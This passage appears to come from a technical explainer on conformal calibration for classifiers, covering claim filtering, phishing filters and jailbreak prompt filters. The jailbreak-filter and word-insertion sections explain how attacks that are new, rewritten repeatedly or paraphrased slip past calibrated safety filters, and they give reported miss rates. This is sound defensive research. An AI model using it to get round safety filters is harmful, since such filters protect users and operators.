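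An answer with no claims left counts as true, so the method can meet a high target by deleting everything. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this is a problem in practice at high targets, even though they gave the models reference texts containing the information needed to answer. For scoring claims, small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did at least as well as large language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

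The guarantee could also fail when the test answers differed from the calibration answers. Chen and colleagues calibrated on GPT-4's answers, tested on those of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and found that the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, especially on maths problems. A company that changes its model should therefore calibrate again. Replacing some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones also pushed the share well below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers brought the share back up to the target, but left many more answers empty.

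### Limiting false alarms in a phishing filter

When there are only two labels, the conformal p-value works the same way on text as on photographs. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use it to limit how often a phishing filter acts on legitimate emails. They calibrate on 2,000 legitimate emails and use each new email's p-value to decide how to handle it. Emails with a p-value above 0.10 go straight through. As the p-value falls, emails go to an analyst, then to a specialist, and at 0.005 or below the system blocks them automatically.

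The experiment tested three scorers at a target of 1%. One was BERT, a small language model trained for the task. The others were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, two older general models that were only asked for a probability of phishing. The table compares the conformal threshold with one tuned on separate labelled emails. About 71% of the unwanted emails were ordinary spam and the rest were phishing.

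| Scorer | Different scores | False alarms, tuned | Caught, tuned | False alarms, conformal | Caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o, average of three runs | 105 | 1.9% | 88.2% | 0.5% | 73.2% |

GPT-4o's poor result comes from tied scores. It gave almost 40,000 emails only ten different scores, and any threshold must treat all emails with the same score alike. Suppose 30 of the 2,000 legitimate calibration emails score 0.7 or higher. A new email that scores 0.7 then has a p-value of 31/2,001, or 1.5%, which is too high to flag at a 1% target. The system can flag only emails with a higher score. In the test, this cut false alarms to 0.1%, but the system missed over 40% of unwanted emails. Temperature scaling cannot help, because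 emails with equal scores still have equal scores afterwards.

Breaking ties at random raised GPT-4o's detection rate to 80%, with a false alarm rate of about 1.1%. But 17% of decisions then depended on the random draw, so the system could block an email on one run and pass it on another. Averaging several runs of the model avoids this but costs more per email.

Bista and colleagues also calibrated on legitimate emails from one collection and tested on another. BERT's false alarm rate rose to 2.1% in one case, and GPT-4o's rose to 1.7% in another. For a company whose ordinary mail keeps changing, these increases matter more than the small gain over a tuned threshold with BERT.

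### Resemblance to the training data

Schmaltz (2026), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, tries to make a text classifier less confident when its input changes. The method replaces the final softmax with

p_i = (2 + q)^(d·z_i) / Σ_k (2 + q)^(d·z_k),

where the z's are the logits. To find q, the method goes through the training texts from the nearest outwards and counts how many in a row have the predicted label and were classified correctly. The number d falls from 1 to 0 as the distance to the nearest training text grows, compared with the distances seen in calibration.

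With two labels and logits of 2 and 0, the ordinary softmax gives a confidence of 0.88. If 98 training texts in a row agree and d is 1, the new confidence is 0.9999. It drops to 0.72 if d falls to 0.1, and to 0.5 if d falls to 0. A further rule accepts only texts with enough support from the training data, using cut-offs chosen on calibration data to reach a target accuracy for each label.

Schmaltz trained classifiers on top of two language models, Phi-3.5 and Mixtral, with a target accuracy of 95%. The table shows the results for Phi-3.5. The sentiment classifier was trained on film reviews. The fact checker was trained on sentences built from templates but tested on statements written by a language model.

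| Test | Softmax: accepted | Softmax: accuracy | New method: accepted | New method: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 84% | 99% | 68% | 99% |
| Social media posts | 9% | 85% | 1% | 100% |
| Fact checking | 41% | 87% | 12% | 100% |

The new method stays accurate under these shifts by rejecting almost everything. Many of the rejections are unnecessary, since Phi-3.5 without the added classifier answered 96% of the posts and got 78% of those right. With Mixtral, the method accepted 2% of the posts and got 95% of them right. A competing Bayesian method accepted 12% with 96% accuracy, though it was right on only 79% of the posts it called negative. These accuracies were measured, and no theorem guarantees them under a new shift.

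### Can a prompt filter limit its misses?

Companies also use classifiers to block jailbreaks. A jailbreak filter can limit false alarms the same way the phishing filter does, but its users also want to know what fraction of attacks get through. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) bounds this fraction by calibrating on attacks instead of ordinary inputs.

The method scores a conversation after each turn and stops it when the score crosses a threshold. Each calibration example is a malicious conversation in which someone has marked the first harmful reply. With 416 such conversations and a target of 95%, the threshold must be set so that the system stops at least 397 of them before the user sees a harmful reply. If a new malicious conversation is exchangeable with the calibration examples, the system then stops it in time with probability at least 95%.

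This bound on misses requires new attacks to be exchangeable with the calibration attacks, so it is consistent with the earlier argument that nobody can limit misses for every kind of bad input. The attacks may be exchangeable if the same pool of testers writes both sets, but they are not when attackers invent new methods or keep rewriting prompts until one gets past the filter. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the bound held in most cases but not all.

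Meeting the bound can also require many false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best filters tested missed between 3% and 13% of attacks written by language models. They missed 20% of attacks written by people against a model with its normal safety training, and 47% against one instructed to comply. Guaranteeing that 95% of the attacks written by people are blocked would mean blocking many more ordinary conversations.

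Published false alarm rates depend heavily on which conversations count as ordinary. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a filter, it stopped none of the harmless conversations in their synthetic data but about 13% of those from WildChat, a collection of real chats. Users can learn very little from a reported rate unless the developer also describes the conversations behind it.

### Certificates for a few changed words

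Certificates for images cover pixel changes up to a set size. For text, they can cover attacks that insert, delete or replace up to a set number of words. Gaussian noise cannot be added to words, so one approach deletes words at random instead.

Suppose a filter makes many copies of an email, deletes each word in each copy with probability 0.9, and labels the email by a majority vote over the shortened copies. If a phisher inserts k words, all of them disappear from a copy with probability 0.9ᵏ, and that copy is then like one made from the original email. So if a share s of the original's copies would be labelled "phishing", at least 0.9ᵏ × s of the altered email's copies will be too. With s = 0.95 and six inserted words, this lower bound is 50.5%, still a majority. With seven it is 45%, so a majority is no longer guaranteed.

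The filter has to recognise phishing from a tenth of the words, which is feasible only if the signs are spread throughout the email. Deleting only half the words would leave more to read, but this argument would then not hold for even one inserted word. In the news-article tests described earlier, full certificates protected fewer texts against three inserted tokens than against one. Such certificates could stop someone from getting past a spam filter by adding a few words. They don't cover a paraphrase that changes most of the words, or a newly written jailbreak, which has no original to compare it with.

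### Testing on later questions and new attackers

A company could test whether these guarantees hold in ordinary use by keeping its model, scores and thresholds unchanged for several months. Each month, people who didn't build the system would check a random sample of its answers and report the share of questions answered, the error rate among those answers and, for claim filtering, how often nothing useful remained. If the promised rates held every month, changes in how people use the model would be less of a problem than the studies so far suggest.

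For prompt filters, the company would also need new teams of attackers who had no part in the calibration and could try repeatedly. It should report each team's miss rate, alongside the false alarm rate on real conversations from the same month. If the bound on the miss rate held for every new team, that would be strong evidence that future attacks resemble past ones closely enough for calibration to work. If it held only for the teams whose attacks had set the threshold, users could not rely on it against other attackers.
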